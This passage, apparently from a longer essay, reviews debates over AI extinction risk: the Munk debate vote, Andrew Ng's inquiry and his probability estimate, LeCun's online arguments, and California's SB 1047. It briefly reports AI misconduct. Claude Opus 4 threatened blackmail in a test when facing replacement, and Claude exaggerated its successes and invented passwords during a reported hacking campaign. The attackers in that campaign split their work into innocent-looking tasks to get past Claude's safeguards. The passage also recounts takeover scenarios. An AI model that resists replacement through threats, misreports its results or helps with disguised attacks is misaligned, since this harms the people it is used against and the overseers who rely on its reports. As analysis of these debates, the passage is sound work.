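Byrnes thought the crux for LeCun was whether LeCun's design would produce a subservient machine. If LeCun came to doubt this, Byrnes expected many of his other arguments to fail as well. For example, LeCun's argument that good people can use their powerful AI to stop bad people's AI requires someone to know how to make a powerful AI that is good.

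That seems right as far as it goes, but LeCun also argues that people won't build AI if they can't make it safe. To worry him, Byrnes would have to win the technical argument and also show that companies and governments would build AI even if they couldn't make it safe.

Byrnes thought Mitchell would need to accept some or all of four claims:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that a given kind of AI is more than 30 years away. Thirty years before the debate, people bragged about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory, and the neural networks behind today's AI were an obscure specialty.
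- Thirty years is part of the foreseeable future. People plan for climate change, cities and their own retirement at least that far ahead.
- Common sense about facts doesn't guarantee caring about what is right, as some sociopaths show.
- Something can be an existential risk without a tested mathematical model to prove it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year, nobody would need a model to take the danger seriously.

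The first two claims are strong and address Mitchell's actual position. She told Griffiths in an interview that she couldn't possibly know what AI would be like in 500 years, so she accepts that at some point before then she can no longer be confident about what AI will be like. Byrnes is asking her to accept that this point comes sooner.

The alien fleet analogy is less persuasive because everyone in that story can see the ships, while Mitchell's complaint is that there is no evidence of a comparable threat from AI. One speaker in Toronto drew a similar contrast using a boat, with Bengio warning of a waterfall ahead and Mitchell questioning whether it existed. To persuade her, Byrnes would have to show her evidence of such a threat in existing AI, and it would have to hold up better than the CAPTCHA story.

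### Counting the votes

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against, and 92% said in answer to a second question that they might change their minds. People do not seem to have agreed at that stage on what the resolution's terms meant. Griffiths read out Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk only after the rebuttals, and a commenter on von Wendt's post wondered whether some people had simply voted to express general pessimism about AI.

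The voting system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for now, and promised to email a ballot to all ticket buyers. The video also showed a result of 61% to 39%, which von Wendt took to be the final vote. A commenter who had seen it thought it "just flashed there randomly without explanation" and might have been a glitch or a small sample.

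The official result, which the organizers posted later, was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reports a 4-point gain for them. Rounding could explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, for instance, those percentages would round to 67 and 64, but the drop of 3.8 points would round to 4.

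Either way it is a small change. Suppose 1,000 people voted each time, and treat the two votes as independent random samples. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between them would typically vary by luck alone, is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. A shift of 3 points is about 1.4 standard errors. Luck would produce a gap at least that big, in one direction or the other, roughly one time in six.

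The real uncertainty is greater because the email voters weren't a random sample. Nobody has said how many there were or who they were, and the people who bought the tickets weren't necessarily the people who had voted in the hall. If opponents were slightly more likely to reply, that alone could produce the whole swing, without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 1,000 people voted the first time and all of them received the email, replies from 35% of the 670 supporters and 40% of the 330 opponents would give a second vote of 64% to 36%.

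A week after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote totals don't show how many people switched, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Even if the same people voted both times, the share who switched could be anything from 3% to 69%. A large majority can also shrink when neither side is more persuasive. If about 9% of each camp had switched sides at random, support would have fallen from 67% to 64%, because there were about twice as many supporters as opponents.

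Intelligence Squared, another debate series, also picks its winner by the change in the vote. But according to *Winning a Debate*, its data show how people moved, such as from undecided to in favor. Similar figures for Toronto would show whether the 92% of the audience who said they were open to persuasion really were.

### Who won

Von Wendt, who called himself "heavily biased", had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and was shocked when he skipped to the end of the video. He knew the numbers might be noise, but he noticed that the people seated behind the stage split almost evenly in the show of hands. He tried to explain why his side had done badly.

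He suspected that Mitchell's dismissiveness had helped LeCun, who came across as the reasonable man in the middle. He also thought her arguments were easier to follow, since the idea that people have always feared new technology needs less explanation than instrumental convergence. He suggested that next time the pro side should explain its main concepts at the start, and perhaps pair Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone.

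This is guesswork about a shift that may not have happened. Von Wendt was also wrong to say that LeCun and Mitchell didn't seem very familiar with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental goals. LeCun had argued about the coffee robot at length in 2019, and Byrnes pointed out that Mitchell had written about these ideas for *Quanta Magazine*. They knew the arguments and rejected them, so explaining the concepts earlier might have helped the audience but would have done little to persuade the two skeptics.

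Several commenters judged the debate differently from von Wendt. One was as surprised by his summary as he had been by the vote. This commenter thought that LeCun and Mitchell had the best points and that Tegmark had relied on authority and tried to shift the burden of proof. Yet they ended up slightly closer to Bengio's position, because the skeptics had only said things they already knew and agreed with. If many people respond to novelty in this way, a debate will tend to move them toward whichever side they have heard less from. Another commenter suggested that this had happened to the audience, which had probably read many alarming articles and few detailed replies.

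A third commenter accepted the orthogonality thesis but thought it shows only that a danger is possible, and put the existential risk at 0.01% at most. Von Wendt replied that humans couldn't survive in most possible states of the world, and that nobody can describe the good states precisely enough to aim at them. Neither argument depends on what happened on stage, so an audience vote can't help to choose between them.

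A vote like the one in Toronto measures, at best, which team moved a particular audience further in one evening, and it does so poorly when half the ballots go out by email. It also doesn't measure whether the speakers changed their positions. None of the four appears to have reported doing so, and they had little reason to, since each had come to defend a known opinion alongside a partner.

In his interviews, Griffiths asked each speaker which opposing argument they gave the most credence to. Mitchell named bad actors, while Tegmark named no argument and talked about how much the recent statement on extinction had encouraged him. LeCun said he had given a lot of thought to how to design AI for safety, and added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." Griffiths had also asked LeCun what he would need to see to become as concerned as Hinton. LeCun explained why he thought Hinton had changed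 his mind and why he disagreed with him, but didn't name anything that would change his own mind.

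## Andrew Ng's 2023 inquiry into extinction risk

On June 5, 2023, seventeen days before the Toronto debate, Andrew Ng asked people who disagreed with him to change his mind. In a video on Twitter, he said he was struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, according to the Fox Business article *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. He said he had great respect for many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement, and he asked whom he should talk to.

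He repeated the request that week in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), his June letter in The Batch. He wrote that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and promised to speak to a few people and report back. He was not neutral, though. That spring he had joined LeCun in a video opposing a proposed six-month pause in AI development, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. His letter cited four commentators who rejected the warnings and nobody who explained them. One was the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng thought this argument was sound, and mentioned an old fear that elevators would cause brain fever. But he was asking about AI because he noticed that prominent scientists shared the fear this time.

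Lang (2023) passed Ng's request on to LessWrong the same day in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*. Readers suggested that Ng talk to Bengio, the safety researcher Paul Christiano or Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. One pointed out that it would be a mess if everyone who could explain the risk wrote to Ng at once.

### The conversation with Hinton

Later that month Ng and Hinton published a conversation. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reported that they agreed AI researchers should look for a consensus on the main dangers, as climate scientists had done on global warming. Policymakers will want technical advice, and Hinton warned that while researchers disagree, others can cherry-pick opinions that suit them. Ng and Hinton also agreed that language models understand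 something of the world.

Hinton thought that if researchers had a better grasp of what AI systems understand, they would probably reach similar conclusions about the risks. Some researchers see a chatbot as little more than statistics about which words occur together. Hinton argued that it turns words into features, and that predicting the next word from the complex interactions of those features is understanding, much like what brains do. Ng already agreed with Hinton about understanding, so his case is a small test of whether such agreement leads to agreement about risk.

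### The Othello experiment

In August Ng defended his view of understanding in another letter to his readers. He admitted there is no agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands or only appears to, but he found one experiment compelling. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 grid and turn over each other's discs. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to continue a game with legal moves, which depend on where the discs are at that moment.

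The researchers wanted to know whether the model kept track of the board or had only learned patterns in the lists. They trained probes, small programs that predict what is on each square from the model's internal activity, and the probes could reconstruct the board. They then altered that activity to represent a different board, and in certain situations the model's moves changed to match. This second result is stronger evidence, because a probe might find information that the model never uses.

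Ng had little doubt that models trained on human text also build world models. That is a big inference to draw from experiments on a 64-square Othello board, and the experimenters were more careful. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, they compared Othello-GPT to a crow that learns the game by listening to people play, and made "no comment" on whether the crow understands what it hears.

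Later results are mixed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. But Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, told the Harvard Gazette (*Does AI understand?*, 2025) that an AI he had tested on routes through Manhattan was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". He and his colleagues then tested whether predictive models could apply what they had learned to a slightly different problem, and in the examples they studied, the models mostly couldn't (MIT, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*).

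Ng accepted that AI understands the world and still rejected the risk of extinction, so settling the debate over world models wouldn't do much to change his view. If a machine understands the world, it is probably more capable, which supports step 1 of the argument for existential risk. But Ng also used understanding as a reason to doubt step 3. His example for the Senate forum was an AI asked to cut carbon emissions, and he thought it would know better than to do that by wiping people out. Mitchell argued much the same in Toronto, although she credits today's systems with far less understanding than Ng does.

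Ng described a test of GPT-4 in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He gave the model a pretend function for starting a global nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead proposed things like a publicity campaign. This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the worry, in which an AI takes an order too literally. But starting a nuclear war is obviously monstrous, so the test doesn't show whether a model would find a subtle loophole, such as shortening a hospital's waiting list by making patients give up. It also can't show how a more capable system with goals of its own would behave.

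Hinton said only that agreement about understanding was likely to bring researchers together, and one exception doesn't refute that. But Ng's case shows that such agreement isn't enough. To change his conclusion, someone would have had to convince him that an AI can know what people want and still do something else.

### What Ng reported back

Ng reported his findings in the Halloween issue of his newsletter in late October 2023, but he had already been arguing against the risk in public for months. In Eye on AI's *Andrew Ng* (2023), a podcast episode released on July 26, seven weeks after he asked people to explain the danger to him, he rejected bioweapons and the paperclip machine as serious threats.

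In the Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (Ng, 2023), Ng gave two examples of what people had told him: somebody might use AI to make a bioweapon, or AI might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

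Ng is right that a bare possibility is a weak reason to act. But he didn't need to prove that AI was harmless. Engineers can't prove that a nuclear power station will never melt down, so they estimate how likely a meltdown is. The comparison with aliens is unfair, because nobody has found any. AI exists, companies are spending billions to make it more capable, and some systems have already pursued badly written goals in ways nobody wanted, like the boat that went round in circles. That is some evidence for the early steps of the argument, though not for extinction.

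Ng could fairly ask why an AI would threaten people and how it would get enough power to do so. He could less fairly insist on the exact method, since a machine more capable than people might find one that nobody has thought of. A bank buys a safe because it knows burglars exist, even if it doesn't know how one would get in. A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a general one, because every detail has to be right. Ng told the Senate forum, quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people tend to overestimate the chance of a disaster they can picture. If the worried researchers had given him a vivid scenario, he could have dismissed it for that reason instead.

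More specific accounts existed than the ones Ng described. Carlsmith had published his six premises two years earlier. The same month Ng made his request, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published a paper that included a story called "The Production Web", which *AI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2023) summarizes. In the story, AI systems learn to copy successful business decisions and gradually take over the economy. People benefit at first, but harmful side effects build up until the systems are out of control, and humanity eventually perishes. Each company has a good reason to go along, though it is less clear why governments would let it get so far.

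Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed the last part, how everyone dies, in a July 2023 discussion that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted on his blog. He said an AI that didn't care about people might build so many power plants that the Earth became too hot for people to survive. This is a definite physical mechanism, but it assumes the AI can already build the plants.

The comparison with extinct species is better than Ng made it sound, because the danger doesn't have to come from a lack of awareness. People who build a dam often know it will harm the fish, but build it anyway because they want the electricity.

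Ng took bioweapons more seriously. By December he was calling deliberate misuse the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. He still doubted that AI would make an attack much easier, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much time you save by speeding up one part of a task. If AI helps with a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains. This argument is good if effort is the main obstacle, but much weaker if would-be attackers can do everything except that one step, because AI could then make an attack possible.

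### Ng writes his own pathway

In the statement he submitted to the Senate forum that December, Ng described the kind of pathway he had been asking for. He broke an AI takeover into three steps and multiplied their probabilities. The middle column below shows his results, and the last column shows the results under less favorable, purely illustrative assumptions.

| Step, over the next 100 years | Ng's estimate | Less favorable assumptions |
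|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 0.1% | 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% |
| Other leading AI systems don't catch or stop it | Under 1% | 10% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Under 1% | 10% |
| All three | Under 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Ng based the first figure largely on how today's models behave, which is weak evidence about systems built decades from now. The second and third figures are also connected, because an AI capable of obtaining nuclear weapons would probably be good at hiding its intentions from other AI systems. The chance of it reaching both steps is therefore higher than it seems when each is judged separately. His calculation also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill, and a gradual loss of control like the one in Critch and Russell's story.

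Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, and he wanted the government to fund more careful estimates. Carlsmith had also multiplied the probabilities of a list of premises and got about 5%, half a million times Ng's figure, though for a broader kind of catastrophe and a shorter period. Writing down a concrete pathway therefore resolved little of the disagreement, but it let Ng and the people he disagreed with see that they were arguing about the probability of each step.

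Ng told the Senate in December that he didn't get it, as he had said in June, but by then he could say which steps he found unlikely and roughly how unlikely. This may be the most useful result of his inquiry. It is impossible to tell how much of it he owed to the people he consulted. In his letters he named only Hinton, and in his Senate statement he mentioned "many of the leading voices" and some biologists without naming any. He also published no estimate in June to compare with the one in December.

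Readers of Ng's letter can't tell why the arguments struck him as vague without knowing what the others told him. The arguments may have been vague, the people he spoke to may have explained them badly, or he may have shortened their answers in his summary. Recordings would have helped, as would asking the people he consulted whether they recognized their arguments in what he wrote.

### From the arguments to the people making them

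Ng had already discussed motives in the Halloween letter. He accepted that many worried people were sincere, but wrote that others had money to gain from spreading fear. He said individuals could earn speaking fees, nonprofits could raise funds to fight "phantoms that they've conjured", and legislators could attract campaign contributions. At about the same time, he accused large technology companies of regulatory capture, and Hinton replied publicly (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

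A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (Ng, 2024), he attributed extinction warnings from people who know a lot about AI mostly to incentives. He argued that entrepreneurs can use such warnings to impress investors, since a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot, and that a company can use them to present itself as the safe alternative to its dangerous competitors. He also thought that some people get attention for mild warnings, make stronger ones and then feel they have to stay consistent.

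Motives matter here to some extent, since Ng began his inquiry because people he respected believed in the risk. If their belief is the evidence, it is reasonable to ask what else might explain it. But Ng didn't show that any of these incentives had influenced Hinton or Bengio, and Hinton had given up his job at Google to speak freely. Ng has interests of his own, since he runs AI Fund, which invests in AI companies. His evidence that talk of extinction was scaring students away from AI came from Kira Learning, one of the companies in which AI Fund invests.

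Ng partly recognized the problem. Near the end of the 2024 letter, he wrote that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", so he preferred to argue about the merits of policies. He also acknowledged that he was strongly in favor of open source. But if he couldn't tell what motivated any particular researcher, his list of incentives was no reason to discount what Hinton or Bengio had said. The letter contained no new argument about whether AI could cause extinction, and Ng didn't mention the people he had consulted the year before.

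## Arguments on social media, 2023 to 2025

Ng published very little of what the people he consulted told him. LeCun, by contrast, argued with his critics on Facebook and Twitter (now X), where anyone could read both sides. The posts give exact words and usually a date, so readers don't have to rely on a participant's summary. But people choose what to post and whom to answer, and they write partly for onlookers, so a curt reply doesn't prove that its author has no better argument.

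The posts also tend to conflate three questions: how dangerous AI is, which rules would help, and why other people are worried. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, restricting open-weight models could be bad policy even if AI might kill everyone.

### The talk against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. LeCun and Ng replied in an online talk in April, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

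Ng said that to harm people, an AI would have to outsmart billions of them who didn't want to be harmed, and he thought this would remain implausible for decades or even centuries. LeCun expected machines to match or surpass people within a few decades, but said nobody can design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist.

LeCun and Ng's arguments against a pause were largely separate from their arguments about existential risk. LeCun called the pause "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. Ng thought that laboratories wouldn't slow down voluntarily and that a law forcing them to would be terrible policy. He preferred more safety research, transparency and auditing. When someone in the audience asked why Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause, LeCun attributed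 this to his political beliefs, especially his distrust of companies that control a technology for profit.

In the talk where LeCun gave his rule about products, he also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development rather than research, and he allowed that whether to stop product development was "a question". The pause was aimed at that kind of work, so his rule doesn't settle the matter as neatly as he suggested.

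Ng's best argument concerned the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to contain certain DNA experiments. He approved of those limits because germs can escape, and even the most powerful governments can't switch off a germ once it has spread. But they can order a company to shut down its servers. This argument is strong for a chatbot that runs on one company's machines but weak for the open-weight models that both men defend, because copies of those models run on computers the developer doesn't control.

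Another listener asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small-scale trial revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product, but nobody should ban AI research. He added that harm is "very difficult to identify before it occurs". His answer is an unusually clear account of what would make him want to stop something, but it depends on the first serious harm being small enough to learn from, as it was with cars. People who fear an AI takeover doubt that it would be.

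### Corporate law, turbojets and teenagers

Later that month LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. LeCun said people already know how to set objectives for superhuman entities, because they use corporate law to do it for corporations. Yudkowsky replied that groups of people don't become much more intelligent as they grow. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every way.

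Readers of a transcript discussed the point. One mentioned the game in which Garry Kasparov beat a huge online team that chose its chess moves by voting. Another objected that most economic work is more like an army than a chess game, because adding people gets more done. LeCun's comparison is fairly, though not entirely, reassuring if AI turns out to be no harder to control than a large company. Readers pointed out that the East India companies took over territories, and that lawmakers developed much of corporate law after companies had done damage. LeCun had written in 2019 that society's failures to control corporations were a more immediate existential threat than AI.

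LeCun didn't explain in the exchange why rules that work on companies would work on something far more intelligent. Instead he accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering that made high school students depressed. Yudkowsky answered that LeCun held a senior job at Facebook, which had contributed to a lot of teenage depression, and that people should still talk about an approaching asteroid even if it upsets teenagers. LeCun replied that this asteroid didn't exist. His complaint about teenagers therefore depends on the question they had already been arguing about, whether the danger is real, because a real danger may justify warnings that distress people.

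Some of the distress is real. Members of a chat group run by the campaign PauseAI described months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating, The Decoder reported in an article on later complaints by LeCun and the AI researcher François Chollet. This is a good reason to talk carefully to frightened people. LeCun was still using the argument in May 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), he told Axios that predictions of an AI "job apocalypse" were making high school students depressed.

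In a reply to Tegmark, LeCun compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expected "a process of iterative refinement" in which mistakes might hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, "but will not wipe out humanity". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (Leong, 2023) reproduces the passage.

Engineers in this comparison could safely wait in 1920 because they would have about nine years between a credible design and a flight. Frank Whittle patented a turbojet in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. Whether AI researchers can wait depends on how long they will have after somebody finds a credible design, and LeCun gave no estimate.

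### No danger, or enough time to stop

LeCun ended his reply to Tegmark by saying that, in the worst case, people wouldn't find a good way to make AI safe and so wouldn't deploy it. Some readers took this to mean that he saw no risk at all. One commenter on the transcript read him more generously, as believing something closer to "We will be able to see the threat and we will stop" than to "there is no threat".

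His other posts support both readings. On April 2, as Lambert reports, he had called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily", which implies that he thought it was possible. But he also wrote that machines that wanted to take over "would have to be specifically designed to do so", which would rule out an accidental takeover.

The two beliefs need different replies. Someone who thinks there is no threat needs to hear why a machine might develop dangerous goals, which was the subject of the 2019 thread about the coffee robot. Someone who thinks people will stop in time may accept all of that, which leaves the questions of how much warning there will be and whether a company like Meta would give up a profitable system in response. That person should also want people to measure the danger and to have some way of slowing down if it looks large. On that reading,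 LeCun and the people he argued with had quite a lot in common.

The amount of warning depends on how fast AI improves. LeCun wrote in April that people worried about AI only because of "the myth of the 'hard take-off'", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone turns on a superintelligent system (DailyAI reproduces the post). The generous commenter also thought an instant takeover very unlikely, but put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at over 10% and suspected that LeCun was ruling that out too. A few months would leave very little time to notice a problem, agree on what it was and persuade competing companies to stop.

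LeCun was also mistaken about his friends' views. In a Facebook discussion in April 2023, he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought there was any significant probability of AI killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called the possibility "not inconceivable". After Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May, LeCun wrote on Twitter that Hinton had "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago", although Hinton had warned in 2015 that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

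### Who gains from the fear

The argument turned to motives in the autumn. On October 29, 2023, three days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Tegmark wrote that he would love to hear LeCun "make arguments rather than acronyms". He added that nobody could refute the case for existential risk with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". In posts collected by DailyAI, LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition.

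Ng made a similar charge that week in the *Australian Financial Review*. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so were creating fear of extinction. He called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea". On October 31 Hinton wrote that Ng was claiming the extinction risk was "a big-tech conspiracy", and said as counterevidence that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risk. VentureBeat noted that only a year earlier Hinton and LeCun had been on the same side, defending deep learning against Gary Marcus.

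Hinton's reply is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the worry, but Ng's accusation as quoted was narrower. Some companies might spread a fear for profit while Hinton holds it sincerely. LeCun's version of the charge allows for sincere people. In a collection of his posts hosted by Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models and data, he endorsed a "recipe" for regulatory capture that includes employing "true believers" and co-opting "useful idiots". This makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can attribute a researcher's worry to self-interest if he has money at stake and to manipulation by others if he doesn't.

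LeCun was also inconsistent about whether the companies believed their own warnings. On October 31 he congratulated Meta, his employer, for "not lying about AI existential risk". Around the same time he wrote that he knew Hassabis, at least, was sincere. He also blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to build AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, though people with such a complex may sincerely believe their warnings. Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture.

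Meta also had something to gain, because it was giving its Llama models away and rules against open release would have hurt it. LeCun and executives from Meta, other AI companies and venture capital firms signed a letter asking President Biden to protect open-source AI. None of this makes him wrong, but it means neither side can settle the question by pointing to the other's motives.

Tegmark asked LeCun why he thought AI wouldn't kill everyone. LeCun responded by defending open research and wrote that he had already made lots of arguments against the doomsday scenarios, which was true, as the 2019 thread shows. But Tegmark rightly maintained that whether AI is dangerous and whether it should be open are separate questions. If superhuman AI would kill everyone, it would do so whether or not one company monopolized it.

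The worried researchers also avoided LeCun's question of whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Hinton suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, since the good guys "will always have bigger ones than the bad guys". Benzinga treated this as a response to LeCun. Hinton's remark is a decent joke about relying on good AI to beat bad AI, but it doesn't address LeCun's worry that a few companies would control everyone's "entire digital diet". Bengio, who shared that worry, had argued with LeCun about safety on Facebook earlier in the month without questioning his sincerity.

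Hinton later tried another approach, writing that by calling the risk tiny, LeCun was putting "a big weight on his own opinion" and hardly any on those of equally qualified experts (*AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, in Benzinga). If two equally good experts put the risk at 0.01% and 10%, someone who trusted them equally would average the two and get about 5%, half the higher estimate but about 500 times the lower. LeCun could reply that experts who share a mistaken assumption don't provide independent evidence. LeCun also claimed that the "vast majority" of AI scientists agreed with him, so each man was appealing to the views of other experts.

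The most popular posts about the dispute dealt more with the people than with the arguments. In the Hugging Face collection, LeCun's post directing readers to his answer to Tegmark has 194 likes. A post in which he admitted giggling at a mocking list of his opponents' psychological flaws has about 1,000. The list called Hinton an "ultra-leftist" and Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist". His most popular post from those weeks, with about 9,000 likes, was a reminder that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

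### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the two sides argued about SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. In its final form, it covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Critical harms included mass deaths from biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

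In a public letter, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill and called it the bare minimum. Ng objected that it regulated a technology instead of its applications. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the bomb than the motor. LeCun argued that if developers were liable for what others did with their technology, they would stop releasing open models, which would hurt startups and universities. He had opposed computing limits the year before, recalling that the PlayStation 2 had exceeded an export limit written for powerful computers.

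The final text dealt with several common objections, though not all of them completely:

| Objection | What the final bill provided |
|---|---|
| A computing limit soon looks arbitrary | A state agency could change it from 2027, and cheap models were exempt |
| Developers would answer for other people's changes | Anyone who spent over $10 million retraining a covered model became responsible for the new version |
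| Nobody can switch off copies of an open model | The duty to shut down applied only to copies the developer controlled |
| Chatbots only repeat public information | Harm from information that was already publicly available didn't count |

LeCun's concern about open models remained partly valid. Since a developer can't supervise downloaded copies, taking reasonable care might have meant not releasing the largest models. Few startups or universities could spend $100 million on training, but many built on models from companies that could.

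The bill also tested the regulatory capture theory. If the companies that warned about extinction wanted strict rules to crush their competitors, they should have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI asked for federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. This is fairly good evidence that the companies did not share a plan to use safety rules against open models, though a company might oppose one bill and still hope for another that suited it better. LeCun now mainly blamed a handful of think tanks that he considered deluded, accusing them of poor judgment rather than greed.

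The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, as the skeptics had wanted. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give people a false sense of security. But he didn't share the skeptics' view of the danger, and wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

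SB 1047 is a hard case for LeCun if he believes that people will see a threat and stop, because outside audits would help them see it and a working off switch would let them stop it. He and Ng could answer that the rules should apply to finished products, but they left open how such rules would catch a model that became dangerous earlier, during training or testing. In September 2025, nearly 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

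### Anthropic's hacking report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. According to the company, the hackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing security for a legitimate firm. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes made up passwords.

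Chris Murphy, a US senator from Connecticut, reacted with alarm on X and called for AI regulation to become a national priority. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He wrote that these people were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

In that short reply, LeCun made a factual claim, a claim about policy and an accusation, but didn't argue for any of them. He didn't say which studies he meant or what was wrong with them. Anthropic had published several alarming results that year, including a test in May in which its model Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, often threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer. An artificial test like that can be interpreted in several ways, but whether a real organization was broken into is a question of fact.

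There were better reasons for doubt than Anthropic's motives. Security researchers complained that the company hadn't published the technical traces others would need to check its claims. The report was also about people misusing an AI, which is weak evidence that an AI would pursue goals of its own. And the hackers had used a closed model, so the case did not obviously support restricting open ones. But Anthropic could detect the hackers and close their accounts, which the developer of an open model could not have done.

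LeCun's suspicion of the companies has some basis, since a company can advertise its product by publishing a frightening report. He told Axios in 2026 that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". But in April 2023 he had said that people should stop and correct a product when its use causes real harm, and Anthropic was reporting such harm. That autumn he had written that AI safety was "in dire need of reliable data", and had hoped that the UK's new AI Safety Institute would supply it. He could have urged Murphy to have independent investigators examine Anthropic's evidence, which would have tested the report regardless of why the company published it.

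## What the skeptics concede: misuse, concentrated power and present harms

The hackers in Anthropic's report were people misusing an AI, and most of the skeptics accept that such misuse will happen. They also accept that AI can spread misinformation, put people out of work and give a few companies too much power. If the two sides share these worries, they might agree on some policies without agreeing about extinction.

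### What each skeptic grants

In June 2023, Ng asked in *Existential Risk?* how AI could drive humanity extinct, and named the risks he did accept: "bias, fairness, inaccurate outputs, job displacement, and concentration of power". By spring 2026 he also found AI-enabled warfare alarming, he wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. That June he added hacking, because Anthropic's model Mythos had become much better at finding flaws in software. He wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* that earlier campaigns for regulation had relied on science fiction, but "This time round, there is actually a legitimate risk."

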